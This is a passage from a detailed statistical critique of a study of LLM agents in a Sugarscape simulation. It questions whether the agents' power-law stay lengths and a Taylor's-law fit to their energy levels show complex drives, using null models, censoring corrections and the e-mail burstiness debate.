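If the exponent came from the wrong formula, the true value could be much lower. The continuous formula returns 4.03 for a true exponent of about 2.4 when it is applied to stays measured in whole steps, with a minimum of one step. At 2.4, about one stay in 45 would last ten steps or more, and the variance would be infinite. Nothing in the paper shows that Masumori and Ikegami made this mistake, but readers can't rule it out without knowing the fitting method and x_min.

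The second decimal place is doubtful in any case. For 1,000 stays measured in whole steps and a true α of 4.03, the standard error would be about 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 180,000 stays.

### Stays cut off by the end of a run

When a simulation ends, some agents will be in the middle of a stay. Recording those stays as complete understates their length. Leaving them out also distorts the data, because long stays are more likely than short ones to be unfinished at the end. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) points out that, either way, the durations lost are mostly long ones.

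The size of the loss can be calculated by counting the steps at which a stay could start and still finish before the run ends. In a run of 200 steps, a stay of 150 steps can finish only if it starts in the first 50. The number of possible starting points falls linearly as stays get longer.

Researchers sometimes try to correct for the loss by fitting a truncated power law, but an exponential cutoff has the wrong shape. *Accessing power-law statistics under experimental constraints* (2022) demonstrates this with simulated waiting times whose true exponent, in that paper's notation, was 0.4. The truncated fit gave an exponent of −0.13 and a cutoff time that was there only because the recording had ended. A formula that accounted for the recording's length recovered the right exponent.

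A growing population, like the one in Masumori and Ikegami's reproduction experiment, makes the problem worse. If the population doubled every 20 steps, half the agents alive at the end would be less than 20 steps old. None of them could have had a stay of 20 steps, whatever their behavior. The missing long stays would make the tail look too steep and the estimate of α too large.

*Estimating inter-event time distributions from finite observation periods in communication networks* (2014) recommends a standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study. It treats an unfinished stay of 12 steps as a stay of at least 12 steps. At each length, it divides the number of stays that ended there by the number that had lasted that long and were still under observation. Someone with the full log could apply the estimator in a few minutes.

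### Stays that depend on each other

The formulas for the standard error and the p-value assume that the values are independent of each other. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) built a process whose values follow an exact power law in the long run, but in which each value depends on the one before. The standard test wrongly rejected the power law nearly every time.

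This happens because correlated data contain less information than the same number of independent values. In Gerlach and Altmann's example, values stayed correlated over about 407 places in the sequence. A sample of 100,000 was therefore equivalent to only about 245 independent values, and the true standard error was roughly 20 times what the usual formula gives.

Their remedy is to shuffle the data, draw a random subsample of about the effective size, run the usual test on it, and repeat. In the artificial example, this reduced the rate of false rejections to the intended 5%. They also applied it to nearly 60,000 earthquakes in southern California. The test rejected the standard law for earthquake magnitudes when they treated the quakes as independent, but not when they allowed for aftershocks and other correlations. They add that passing such a test never confirms a law.

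The stays of LLM agents are unlikely to be independent. An agent that keeps rewriting nearly the same note, as Agent0 did, could have several long stays in a row. Agents in the same area also see the same food and can send each other messages. Ten thousand stays from one run may give only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. Separate runs with different random starts would help, since agents in one run can't affect those in another.

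### When the test is too strict

Large samples create the opposite difficulty. No real data set follows a simple formula perfectly, so with enough data a test will find some deviation and reject any curve. Ferres and Gonçalves saw this in 2.1 billion movements by mobile-phone users in Chile. The tail passed as a power law in samples of 1,000 to 100,000, the range of the classic studies, but failed in samples of several million. They had other evidence that the power law was wrong, but the lognormal did not fit perfectly either. Both curves failed the bootstrap test for more than 95% of the individual records they tested.

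Tests sometimes reject a power law because of a trivial deviation. Lin and Newberry (2023), in *Tunable Robustness in Power-Law Inference*, drew samples of 500 values from a true power law that began at 1 and added random errors of about 0.2. On a plot, the samples with and without errors looked almost the same. A test that should reject 5% of true power-law samples rejected 97% of those with errors, or 93% when the errors grew in proportion to the values. The errors also shifted the estimated exponent by around 10%.

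Lin and Newberry solve this by sorting the values into logarithmic bins and then using a likelihood designed for binned data. Unlike a line drawn through the bins, the likelihood accounts for how many values each bin holds. When each bin's upper limit was four times the previous one's, false rejections fell to about 5% or 6%.

The method reversed several verdicts on the data that Clauset and colleagues had collected. Earthquakes and billionaires' fortunes now passed. Earthquakes had failed partly because the records contained too many magnitudes that were multiples of 0.5, probably from rounding. The largest 520 wildfires had passed an unbinned test with the same x_min, but they failed when wide bins focused the test on the overall shape of the curve.

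Wide bins, however, make the test less able to detect data that don't follow a power law. In samples of 500 from a particular lognormal distribution that resembles a power law, the test rejected the power law 78% of the time with bins that doubled in width and 37% of the time with bins that tripled. Beyond a factor of four, the test became useless. The bin width that best prevented false rejections was therefore close to one at which the test accepts almost any data.

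Binning would help very little with the agents' stays. If α is 4.03, a first bin covering stays of one to three steps holds more than 99% of the data. Time steps in a simulation are also exact, so there is less recording error to remove. Errors are more likely to come from the definitions, such as whether a pause to reproduce ends a stay.

How strict a test should be depends on what the researcher wants to do with the result. Clauset and colleagues note that an engineer planning for heavy internet traffic may need to know only that the tail is heavy, not whether it is a power law or a lognormal. Someone who wants to infer the process behind the data may need the exact form, since different processes can produce different curves. Masumori and Ikegami use their curves to infer the process behind their data.

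### Range and mechanism

By one rule of thumb, the data should form a roughly straight line on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes, for example from 1 to 100 steps and from 1 to 100 occurrences. This is only a minimum, because a wide lognormal can also meet it. But it rules out many published power laws, including the one for seal movements, which covered less than one order of magnitude.

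Stays with α = 4.03 would probably meet the rule only in a very large sample. If the power law began at one step, only about one stay in 3.7 million would last 100 steps or more. Even with 100 stays per agent, a researcher would need about 37,000 agents to expect one stay that long. A smaller exponent makes the rule much easier to meet.

A good fit over a wide range doesn't explain why the data follow a power law. The relation between body size and metabolic rate is unusually well supported because it holds from bacteria to whales and biologists have a theory of why it should be a power law. Most reported power laws have no such theory. Many different processes can also produce the same exponent, and one of the simplest is pooling data from unlike sources.

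When a power law and a lognormal fit equally well, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a theoretical reason to prefer one of them. For the agents' stays, a proposed mechanism would have to explain a specific decline in the chance of leaving a place. With α = 4.03 and x_min = 1, that chance would be 93% after an agent's first step there, about 26% after ten steps, and only 3% after 100.

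## Why does Taylor's law appear without any drive?

Amounts that can't fall below zero tend to vary more in groups where they are larger on average. Several ordinary processes make this tendency follow Taylor's law, variance = a × mean^b, with b between 1 and 2. Masumori and Ikegami report a b of 1.80, which is in this range.

Xu (2015), in *Taylor's Power Law*, traces the law's formula to C. I. Bliss, who used it for Japanese beetle larvae in 1941. Taylor (1961), in *Aggregation, Variance and the Mean*, showed that it held for many species by fitting it to 24 sets of counts covering at least 22 species. He believed that b contained information about how the members of a species cluster in space, which would mean that b reflects behavior.

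However, b takes similar values for things that have no behavior. Fronczak and Fronczak (2009), in *Origins of Taylor's power law for fluctuation scaling in complex systems*, give 1.43 for hourly counts of cars on Minnesota roads, 1.61 for the number of genes in stretches of a human chromosome, and 1.87 for the daily turnover of stocks in New York. Nobody could tell from these exponents that drivers and traders have goals and genes do not.

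### Two simple cases

Suppose food appears in a patch at random, with the same small chance p at each of n moments. The number of items then has mean np and variance np(1 − p). When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the variance almost equals the mean and the counts approximately follow a Poisson distribution. Patches that average 4 items have a variance of about 4, and patches that average 100 have a variance of about 100, so Taylor's law holds with a = 1 and b = 1.

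Suppose the groups differ only in scale, so one group's values are another's multiplied by a constant c. The mean and each value's distance from it scale by a factor of c, so the variance, which averages the squared distances, scales by c². Taylor's law then holds with b = 2. For example, a set of lengths recorded in feet and again in inches would satisfy the law exactly.

Brown and Cohen describe b = 2 as equivalent to a constant coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This could happen if all the agents followed the same rule, but some lived where food was twice as plentiful and every one of their energy levels was twice as high as a result.

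### Counts with varying rates

Many real counts combine the two cases. A word may occur at random within a book, but its underlying rate differs from book to book. Allegri and colleagues derive how this affects the variance.

Let λ be the underlying rate in one sample. Given λ, the count is Poisson, so its variance is λ, and this averages out to the overall mean μ. The rates themselves also vary between samples. If Ω is the square of their coefficient of variation, they add Ωμ² to the variance. The total is

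variance = μ + Ωμ².

This isn't a power law, but it can look like one. On logarithmic axes, its slope at any point is

(1 + 2Ωμ) / (1 + Ωμ).

| Ωμ | Local slope |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 1.99 |

For example, if the standard deviation of the rates is 20% of their mean, Ω is 0.04. A count that averages 100 then has a variance of 100 + 400 = 500, and the slope at that point is 1.80.

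Xu notes that Geoffrey Beall used this formula for insect counts in 1942, when it was already an alternative to the power law. Allegri and colleagues add an explanation of why a straight line so often fits anyway. Different words, species or genes have different values of Ω, so their curves bend at different points. A plot that pools them mixes these curves and can look like a single line with a slope between 1 and 2.

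They tested this by splitting each data set in two, grouping the words or species by Ω in one half, and checking whether the same groups had similar values in the other. In most of the data sets the groups did, and the quadratic formula fitted better than a power law.

On this account, b also depends on how much data the researcher collects. Rare items pull b toward 1 because chance dominates their counts. Larger samples raise every μ and push b toward 2. Two teams could therefore report different exponents for the same system if one counted for longer.

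### Identical agents can follow the law

A group of agents can produce Taylor's law without any lasting differences between them, although Masumori and Ikegami take their fit as a sign of diversity among agents. *Random Sampling of Skewed Distributions Implies Taylor's Power Law of Fluctuation Scaling* (Cohen and Xu, 2015) shows that the law appears when all the values are drawn from one skewed distribution and divided into blocks at random.

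When most values in a distribution are small and a few are very large, some blocks get more of the large values than others by chance. A large value raises its block's mean, and it also raises the variance because it lies far from the other values. Blocks with high means therefore tend to have high variances, even though every block came from the same source.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let M be the distribution's mean, V its variance and μ₃ the average cubed distance from the mean. For blocks of n values, the covariance between a block's mean and its variance is μ₃/n, and the variance of the block means is V/n. A line through the blocks thus has a slope of about μ₃/V. Switching to logarithmic axes multiplies this by M/V, which gives

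b ≈ μ₃M / V² = skewness / coefficient of variation,

where skewness is μ₃ divided by V^1.5. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2 and a coefficient of variation of 1, so b is about 2. The gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential, always gives 2. A Poisson distribution gives 1. A bell curve has no skewness and gives 0.

Cohen and Xu also tried this on red oaks at 218 points in a New York forest. They assigned the points to 14 blocks at random, fitted Taylor's law, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The median b was 0.84, and 95% of the values lay between 0.01 and 1.60. Their formula predicted 0.75. When they used four groupings based on forestry or geography, such as watersheds, b ranged from 0.26 to 0.99, which was within the range that random blocks produced.

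The formula assumes that the blocks differ only by chance. In three of the four groupings, the average density of oaks differed too much between blocks for that to be true, yet the predicted b was still reasonable. A b that matches the formula therefore doesn't prove that the groups are identical, and a good fit to Taylor's law doesn't prove that they differ.

The Sugarscape energies are skewed in the way the formula requires, with most of them near the minimum of 150 units. Anyone with the log could test the diversity claim directly:

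1. Pool the energy levels from all reproductions.
2. Deal them out to the agents at random, keeping each agent's number of reproductions the same.
3. Fit a and b again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and see where the real values fall.

If the shuffled data usually gave a similar line, the line would not be evidence about individual strategies. A more direct test of diversity is whether the agents' average energies differ more than in the shuffled data. Even if they do, some of the difference could come from where each agent lived and how much food was nearby.

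### Most arrangements give a similar line

Xiao, Locey and White (2014), in *A process-independent explanation for the general form of Taylor's Law*, go further and leave out the process. They start from a total number of individuals and a number of groups, and consider every way to divide the individuals among the groups. Four beetles on two plots can split 4 and 0, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2, if it doesn't matter which plot is which. Ecologists call the full list the feasible set.

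Xiao and colleagues took 115 published examples of Taylor's law. For each mean in each example, they kept the real total and number of groups and drew 1,000 random divisions from the feasible set. They then fitted Taylor's law to the random versions.

| Source of the variances | Average R² | Share with b between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, order of groups ignored | 0.88 | 85% |
| Random, order of groups counted | 0.93 | 75% |
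| Real, across places | 0.80 | 78% |
| Real, over time | 0.86 | 89% |

The random divisions followed the law at least as closely as the real populations did. The Sugarscape fit has an R² of 0.816, lower than both random averages. Those averages come from counts with no floor, so they are not a null model for the agents' energy, but they show that an R² of this size is unremarkable for Taylor's law.

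The feasible set was much worse at predicting b for a particular population. Even with the better of the two methods, the real b fell outside the central 95% of random values in 40% of the examples across places and 29% of those over time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the general form of the law is probably statistical, but the exact exponent may still carry ecological information.

*Sample and population exponents of generalized Taylor's law* (Giometto, Formentin and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to be careful with the exponent b as well. It studies populations that grow or shrink by a random factor at each step, for instance doubling or falling to a quarter. In theory, b can take many values in this model, depending on how often good and bad periods alternate. But a researcher who follows a limited number of populations for long enough will find a b close to 2, whatever the theoretical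 value.

This happens because the largest population eventually becomes much larger than the rest combined. If there are R populations and the largest has size X, the mean is about X/R and the variance about X²/R, or R times the square of the mean. R stays fixed as X changes, so the exponent b is 2. Giometto and colleagues simulated 10,000 populations for 400 steps and found b = 2. With a million populations and only 10 steps, they recovered the theoretical exponents instead. The number of populations needed to recover those exponents grows exponentially with the length of the study, so collecting more populations soon stops helping. In the published version, Giometto, Formentin and colleagues (2015) write that an exponent near 2 "may indeed be a statistical artifact".

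This result doesn't explain the 1.80, because Masumori and Ikegami fitted the energy of individual agents, not population sizes. It would be relevant if someone ran the reproduction experiment many times and compared how many agents each run produced.

### Null models for the Sugarscape fit

To explain the Sugarscape result, a null model based on one of these processes has to reproduce the reported numbers, and the obvious candidates don't.

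Take an agent that gathers energy steadily and, once it has 150 units, has the same chance of reproducing at every step. Its energy at reproduction is 150 plus an excess that follows an exponential distribution. An exponential's standard deviation equals its mean, so an agent that averages μ has a variance of (μ − 150)². If agents differ in how much food is nearby, they lie along this curve, and its slope on logarithmic axes is

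2μ / (μ − 150).

At a mean of 200, the slope is 8, far above 1.80. The variance is 2,500, whereas the reported fit gives about 14,700. Making the agents identical doesn't lower the slope, because Cohen and Xu's formula also gives 8 (a skewness of 2 divided by a coefficient of variation of 0.25).

The model of Allegri and colleagues does no better with a single value of Ω. Its slope is 1.80 when Ωμ = 4, but the variance is then only 5μ, or 1,000 at a mean of 200. Raising Ω until the variance reaches 14,700 increases the slope to 1.99. Energy also isn't a simple count, since each food source adds 50 units at once. If we count food sources instead, the variance formula becomes 50μ + Ωμ², and matching the same variance gives a slope of 1.32. A mixture of Ω values could perhaps match both the slope and the variance, but someone would have to show that the simulation produces such a mixture.

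With Ωμ = 4, the model gives exactly the reported b of 1.80, and its error of a factor of nearly 15 appears only in the variance. A proper test therefore has to compare the prefactor a as well as b. The value of a also depends on the units. The reported a of 1.06 would be about 0.48 if measured in food sources instead of energy units, while b would stay at 1.80. So a being close to 1, as it is for Poisson counts, has no special meaning here.

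The floor of 150 also causes a problem for the reported fit. An agent can average exactly 150 only if it reproduces at 150 every time, so the variance there must be zero, but the fitted line gives about 8,800. Averages slightly above 150 still limit the variance. Xu notes that the variance of n non-negative values is at most n times the square of their mean. For the energy above the floor, this makes the largest possible variance n(μ − 150)².

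| Agent's average energy | Variance from the reported fit | Variance from the exponential null model | Fewest reproductions that allow the reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 11,600 | 625 | 19 |
| 200 | 14,700 | 2,500 | 6 |
| 250 | 22,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 300 | 30,500 | 22,500 | 2 |
| 400 | 51,200 | 62,500 | 2 |

An agent that averages 200 over two reproductions can have a variance of at most 5,000, which happens when one reproduction is at 150 and the other at 250. To reach a variance of 14,700 with the same average, it needs at least six reproductions, for example five at 150 and one at 450. But most reproductions took place near 150, and most agents in a growing population are too young to have reproduced six times.

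Several things could reconcile the line with the floor. The line may rest mainly on agents with high averages, for which the reported variances are easily possible. The fit may also have left out agents that always reproduced at the same energy, because a variance of zero has no logarithm. That would remove some of the points that most clearly contradict the line.

Masumori and Ikegami may instead have used the energy left after an agent paid the 150 units. Subtracting 150 from every value lowers the mean but leaves the variance unchanged, so the exponential null model becomes variance = mean², with a = 1 and b = 2. These values are much closer to the reported 1.06 and 1.80, although at a mean leftover of 50 units the null model's variance would still be about twice that of the reported fit. Their histogram shows the energy before payment, so this reading is less likely, but the paper doesn't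 say which values were fitted.

Formulas leave out the changing food supply, the crowding and the births partway through the run, so a better null model would put simple programmed agents into the same grid. They could walk to the nearest visible food and reproduce with a fixed chance at each step once they had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami report no comparison of this kind for energy at reproduction, so it isn't known whether agents with no drive would produce the same line.

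The exponential model's failure is not evidence of a drive either, because it only rules out agents that gather steadily and reproduce at a constant rate. An agent that usually reproduces at once, but sometimes repeats its last note for many steps while still collecting food, would also have a larger variance than the exponential model allows.

### Too few reproductions per agent

Taylor and his colleagues later recommended at least five blocks with at least 15 observations in each. For the Sugarscape fit, each agent would have to reproduce 15 times, which would use 2,250 units of energy. That is about three-quarters of what the study's best forager gathered in 200 steps alone on the grid. Most agents in the reproduction experiment were born partway through the run, so few, if any, could have reproduced 15 times.

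A variance estimated from so few values is mostly noise. With two values drawn from a bell curve, the estimate falls between 0.001 and 5 times the true variance in 95% of cases. With 15 values, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 1.9 times. If the data are skewed, a small sample also usually misses the rare large values, so it tends to underestimate the variance and, to a lesser extent, the mean.

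Ordinary regression also assumes that the values on the horizontal axis are exact and that errors on the two axes are unrelated. Neither is true here, because each agent's mean and variance come from the same few reproductions. One unusually high value raises both, which is the effect Cohen and Xu describe.

Even if the agents really do differ, the fitted b is roughly a weighted average of the true slope between agents and the slope that chance alone would produce. Chance gets more weight when each agent reproduced fewer times. A researcher could check how serious this is by refitting the line with only the agents that reproduced most. If b changed a great deal, the original value would depend more on the sample size than on the agents.

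### When b can still be informative

Many ecologists accept that Taylor's law has statistical causes but still find b useful. They argue that a baseline makes departures from it more interesting. When Allegri and colleagues applied their model to gene activity in human tissues, Ω was not stable between the two halves of the data, and a power law fitted better than their formula. This departure led them to suggest differences between donors, laboratory batches or cell types as possible causes, but it didn't show which was responsible.

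Tippett and Cohen (2016) give an example of such a comparison in *Tornado outbreak variability follows Taylor's power law of fluctuation scaling*. They studied 1,361 tornado outbreaks in the United States between 1954 and 2014 and calculated a mean and a variance for each year. For the number of tornadoes per outbreak, b was 4.3. The average number per outbreak rose over the period, and a model of random multiplicative growth predicted a b of 3.98, which is within the margin of error.

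They also measured severity by combining the length of each tornado's path with its strength. This gave a b of 2.77, but severity showed no clear trend over the whole period for growth to explain. Cohen and Xu's sampling formula predicted a b of 2.71, and its predicted a also agreed with the data. So the same outbreaks followed Taylor's law on both measures, and chance variation was enough to explain it for severity. The match required leaving two extreme outbreaks out of the calculation because they had a large effect on the estimated skewness.

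A change in b between conditions may be more informative than a single value. Fronczak and Fronczak found different exponents for the same species of sparrow on the prairie and in the Rocky Mountains. In a model by Kilpatrick and Ives, competition between species lowers b. But ecologists have argued for decades over how much b reflects the species and how much the environment or plot size. John Downing claimed in 1986 that b varied with the environment and the scale of sampling, and Taylor and his colleagues disputed his methods and data.

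Researchers could control the conditions much more closely for AI agents. They could make food scarce in some runs and plentiful in others, or remove the sentence about death from the prompt, and see whether b changed. They would also need to run the null model under each condition. In the exponential model, an agent in a rich area might average 300 units at reproduction, where the slope is 4. If it gathered food at a third of the rate, its average would fall to 200 and the slope would double to 8, even though its rule for reproducing stayed the same.

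## What makes waiting times look like a power law?

Very simple rules can produce power-law stays, for example when an agent's chance of leaving differs from one stay to the next or falls as a stay gets longer. But Masumori and Ikegami took power-law stays and exponential moves as a sign that staying involves more complex decisions than moving.

### Staying without memory

If an agent has the same chance p of staying put at every step, the probability that its stay lasts longer than k steps is p^k. The lengths of its stays then follow a geometric distribution, the discrete version of the exponential. With p = 0.9, the average stay lasts 10 steps, about 35% of stays last longer than that, and only one in 38,000 lasts longer than 100 steps.

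This agent has no memory, and its chance of leaving at the next step, which statisticians call the hazard, is 10% however long it has stayed. A constant hazard gives a geometric distribution of stays. For a power law, the hazard falls as the stay gets longer, so an explanation of power-law stays has to account for that fall.

### Stays with different chances

Perhaps the agent is likely to stay beside food and unlikely to stay in an empty area. Suppose that p remains fixed during each stay but varies between stays according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are a and b′, which are unrelated to the a and b of Taylor's law. Averaging p^k over all the stays gives

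P(stay > k) = Γ(a + k) Γ(a + b′) / [Γ(a) Γ(a + b′ + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, this probability falls as k^(−b′). Under a power law it falls as k^−(α−1), so α = b′ + 1, and the reported exponent of 4.03 needs a b′ of 3.03.

The tail depends on the rare stays in which the agent is very unlikely to leave at each step. A stay is likely to reach 100 steps only if the chance of leaving at each step is around 1% or less, and b′ determines how rare such stays are. When b′ is close to 3, stays with at most a 0.5% chance are about one-eighth as common as stays with at most a 1% chance.

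The other parameter, a, mainly affects short stays. With a = 0.24, the mixture gives 926 one-step stays in a log of 1,000 stays, the same as a power law with α = 4.03. It gives 53 stays of two steps, 12 of three and about 9 of four to nine, compared with 57, 11 and 6 for the power law. Random variation would usually hide differences this small.

Here b′ describes how p varies across stays. If each agent had its own permanent p instead, agents that rarely leave would contribute fewer stays to the log, and the exponent would be b′ + 2, where b′ describes how p varies across agents.

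Medical researchers use the same formula for couples trying to conceive. *Parameter estimation of beta-geometric model with application to human fecundability data* (2014) describes a model in which each couple has a constant chance of conceiving each month, but the chance differs between couples. Couples with a high chance tend to conceive early, so those still trying after a year have a lower chance on average, even though no couple's chance has changed.

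*On Divisibility Properties of Zipf Law and Relatives* (2026) points out that the same thing happens in any mixture of geometric distributions. It also shows that a power law on whole numbers is itself such a mixture. A list of stay lengths, however long, therefore can't rule out agents that have no memory and differ from each other in their chances of leaving.

A mixture of two or three exponentials may be enough to look like a power law. Sleep researchers often report the same pairing as Masumori and Ikegami, with exponential distributions for bouts of sleep and power laws for bouts of waking. Chu-Shore, Westover and Bianchi (2010), in *Power Law versus Exponential State Transition Dynamics*, tested how easily a mixture of exponentials could be mistaken for a power law. They combined three exponentials with average lengths of 1, 6 and 60 time units, and the 38,000 simulated bouts formed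 a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. With two exponentials, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test often failed to reject the power law in samples of 40 bouts, about one night's worth, but almost always rejected it in samples of 640.

### A chance of leaving that falls

The hazard may also really fall during each stay. Suppose an agent that has stayed for k steps leaves with probability c/k. Each step multiplies the chance that the agent is still there by 1 − c/k, and over many steps that chance falls as k^(−c). The lengths of stay then follow a power law with exponent α = c + 1, so an exponent of 4.03 requires a hazard of about 3/k. This hazard can apply only after the first three steps, because a probability can't exceed 1.

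*Social network dynamics of face-to-face interactions* (Zhao, Stehlé and colleagues, 2011) uses a rule of this kind to model conversations. At a conference in Greece, 175 people wore badges that recorded when two of them faced each other at close range. The 14,520 contacts lasted 46 seconds on average, but some were much longer, and the durations roughly followed a power law. In the model, durations are exponential if the chance of ending a contact is constant, but follow a power law if that chance falls in inverse proportion to the time already spent in the contact. Zhao and colleagues call this falling chance reinforcement and offer it as a possible explanation for the durations they measured.

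*The temporal dynamics of group interactions in higher-order social networks* (2023) measured the hazard directly and found that people were less likely to leave a group the longer they had been in it. But its curves combine many people, and a combined curve would also fall if each person had a constant chance of leaving but some had a higher chance than others.

An LLM agent that rereads its own notes could become more likely to stay the longer it has stayed. After one step in place, one of the three notes in a Sugarscape agent's prompt may give reasons for waiting, and after three steps all of them may. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they read, so each such note could make the next "stay" more likely. Agent0, whose notes are nearly identical, may be an example.

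This is only a hypothesis, and it may not explain a power-law tail. Once all three notes favor staying, another step may add nothing new, in which case the hazard would level off after about three steps and the tail would be exponential. The hazard could keep falling if the notes kept changing, for example by growing longer or including a step count, but the prompt limits each note to 1,000 characters.

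A researcher could test the hypothesis by removing or swapping the agents' notes, since the saved prompts are enough to repeat any turn. The researcher could pick turns on which agents had already stayed for one, five or twenty steps, send each prompt to the model 100 times, and count how often it chose to leave. They could then repeat this with the notes removed, or swapped between agents in similar surroundings that had stayed for different lengths of time. Swapping is the better comparison, because an empty memory may suggest to the model that the agent has only just arrived. If the chance of leaving depended on whose notes the prompt contained, the notes would be at least part of the cause.

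### The dispute over e-mail

In the 2000s, researchers argued over explanations like these for the waiting times in people's e-mail. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005), Barabási studied e-mail records from a university and reported that the gaps between one user's e-mails followed a power law with α close to 1. The user's reply times followed a similar curve.

Barabási explained power-law waiting times with a model of a person working through a list of tasks. At each step, the person does the most urgent task and adds a new one of random urgency. Urgent tasks get done almost at once, while a few less urgent ones wait for a very long time. In simulations, the waiting times followed a power law with an exponent of 1, even when the list had only two tasks. When the simulated person picked tasks at random, the waiting times followed an exponential distribution.

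On this account, heavy tails are a sign that people set priorities. Other researchers had found heavy tails in the foraging of birds, so Barabási also suggested that animals may have evolved a similar way of choosing between tasks. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* later extended the explanation to letters, web browsing, library visits and stock trading.

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005), in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, reanalyzed the same records, which covered 3,188 accounts over 83 days, and argued that a lognormal fitted much better than a power law. One user who sent about eight e-mails a day had a typical gap of about 45 minutes, whereas a power law has no typical gap. Stouffer and colleagues also objected to the task-list model because, in the version that supposedly described people best, the simulated person did 99.9%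 of tasks as soon as they arrived.

In *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, Barabási, Goh and Vazquez answered that the records were too short to tell a power law from a lognormal and that only the tail mattered. They attributed many of the very short gaps between emails to the mail system, which split long lists of recipients into batches. They also objected that the critics had no mechanism that would produce a lognormal.

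In a longer paper, *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral removed duplicate e-mails and kept 1,152 typical users. The gaps still looked lognormal. Reply times fitted a combination of two lognormals, one centered on about an hour and the other on about two days. Even when they gave the power law a starting probability of 95%, their calculation reduced it to almost zero. That result overstates their case, because they put p-values into Bayes' theorem instead of the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Their plots are more persuasive, because the logarithms of the gaps formed a bell curve, whereas a power law with α = 1 would give a flat line.

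*A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009) then offered a model in which a person starts e-mail sessions at random, at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week. During a session, the person may send several more messages in quick succession. Nights and weekends produce long gaps and sessions produce short ones, so the model doesn't need to assume that people rank their tasks.

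They tested the model on 394 users and rejected it for only one. The same test rejected a truncated power law with α = 1 for 344 of them. At this threshold, a correct model should fail for about 20 of the 394 users by chance, so the single failure suggests that the test was too easy for such a flexible model. The 344 failures are still strong evidence against that power law.

But daily and weekly cycles explain only part of the pattern. In *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication*, Jo, Karsai and colleagues (2011) analyzed 322 million calls by 5.2 million people. They removed the cycles by stretching time during busy hours and compressing it during quiet ones, and the heavy tails remained. They calculated burstiness, a measure that is 0 for memoryless events and approaches 1 for extreme bursts. For one very active user, it fell from 0.47 to 0.25 when they removed the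 weekly cycle.

Jo and colleagues suggest that the way people carry out tasks may account for the rest. Their method doesn't remove the effects of sessions of calls or of slow changes in how often a person phones, so either could also account for it.

Slow changes in how often people wrote had a large effect on the waiting times between their letters. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *On universality in human correspondence activity*, studied 16 letter writers, including Einstein, whose recorded rate of writing rose about 50-fold during his life, partly because secretaries kept better records. The study divided each writer's life into segments of about a year. Within a segment, the waiting times had a roughly exponential tail, and combining the segments produced the heavy tail.

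Essentially the same model, with different rates, fitted both letters and e-mail. Other researchers had concluded that the two were fundamentally different activities because their exponents differed. Malmgren and colleagues therefore warn against inferring different mechanisms from different exponents.

### The same exponent without decisions

In *Static heterogeneity generates apparent universality in first-passage bursty dynamics*, Møller, Rahe and colleagues (2026) held the tip of a microscope over a silver surface and recorded when drifting molecules passed beneath it. The gaps between passages resembled a power law over about two orders of magnitude. The average exponent was 0.94, close to the value of 1 that Barabási reported for e-mail.

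In simulations by Møller and colleagues, a molecule drifting under a tip with a smooth pull gave an exponent of about 1.5. Making the pull slightly uneven from place to place lowered the exponent to about 1. The unevenness never changed during a run, and the simulated molecules had no memory or priorities. Real molecules don't make decisions either, so decisions can't explain the measured exponent. The proposed cause, an uneven pull, is less certain than the exponent itself because the researchers designed the simulated pull to reproduce the experiment and did not measure its unevenness directly.

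### Complex stays and simple moves

In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, the same model answers the same question on every turn, whether the agent has been staying or moving. A stay ends when the model picks a different action, and a moving spell ends when it picks "stay". Staying could involve a separate, more complex kind of decision, but the setup doesn't require one.

What the agent sees could explain why the two curves differ. An agent that stays sees much the same surroundings on its next turn, so whatever made staying attractive is probably still there. An agent that moves sees new cells. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of continuing what it is doing in half of all situations and a 90% chance in the other half. If the situation doesn't change during a spell, about 17% of spells last longer than 10 steps. If the agent meets a new random situation at every step, its chance of continuing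 averages 50%, and only about one spell in 1,000 lasts that long.

The lengths of an agent's stays and moves follow an exact geometric distribution if its situation is new at every step, but a mixture of geometric distributions if the situation lasts. The mixture can have a power-law tail if the situations vary in the right way. Moving changes what the agent sees, so one simple rule could produce both power-law stays and exponential moves. Nobody has tested this on the agents' logs.

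Exponentially distributed moving times don't show that the agent's reasoning is simple, either. An agent might think at length on every turn and stop to rest whenever it reached food. If it came across food at random, at a constant rate, its moving times would be roughly exponential. Masumori and Ikegami also write that changes in "movement direction" follow the simpler rules, but they measured how long agents kept moving, and an agent can change direction many times before it stops.

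Language models don't automatically produce heavy-tailed timing. In *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated volunteers in Shenzhen, where many real volunteers take on tasks in bursts. When the model's output alone determined whether an agent acted, none of the agents was bursty. Their median burstiness was −0.14, which indicates slightly more regular timing than a memoryless process would produce.

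Zhang and colleagues then added a program that made agents more likely to act soon after they had last acted, and the median rose to about 0.37. The bursts therefore came from the added program, while the model still chose the tasks. Gaps between volunteer tasks differ from stays on a grid, but the result is still a reason to check the notes, the food and the rules of the Sugarscape world before attributing the stays to complex reasoning by the model.

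### Telling the explanations apart

Someone with Masumori and Ikegami's log could start by plotting a hazard curve, which shows, for each length k, what share of the stays that lasted at least k steps ended at step k. The curve for all stays together will fall as k grows, whichever explanation is correct, so it has to be broken down.

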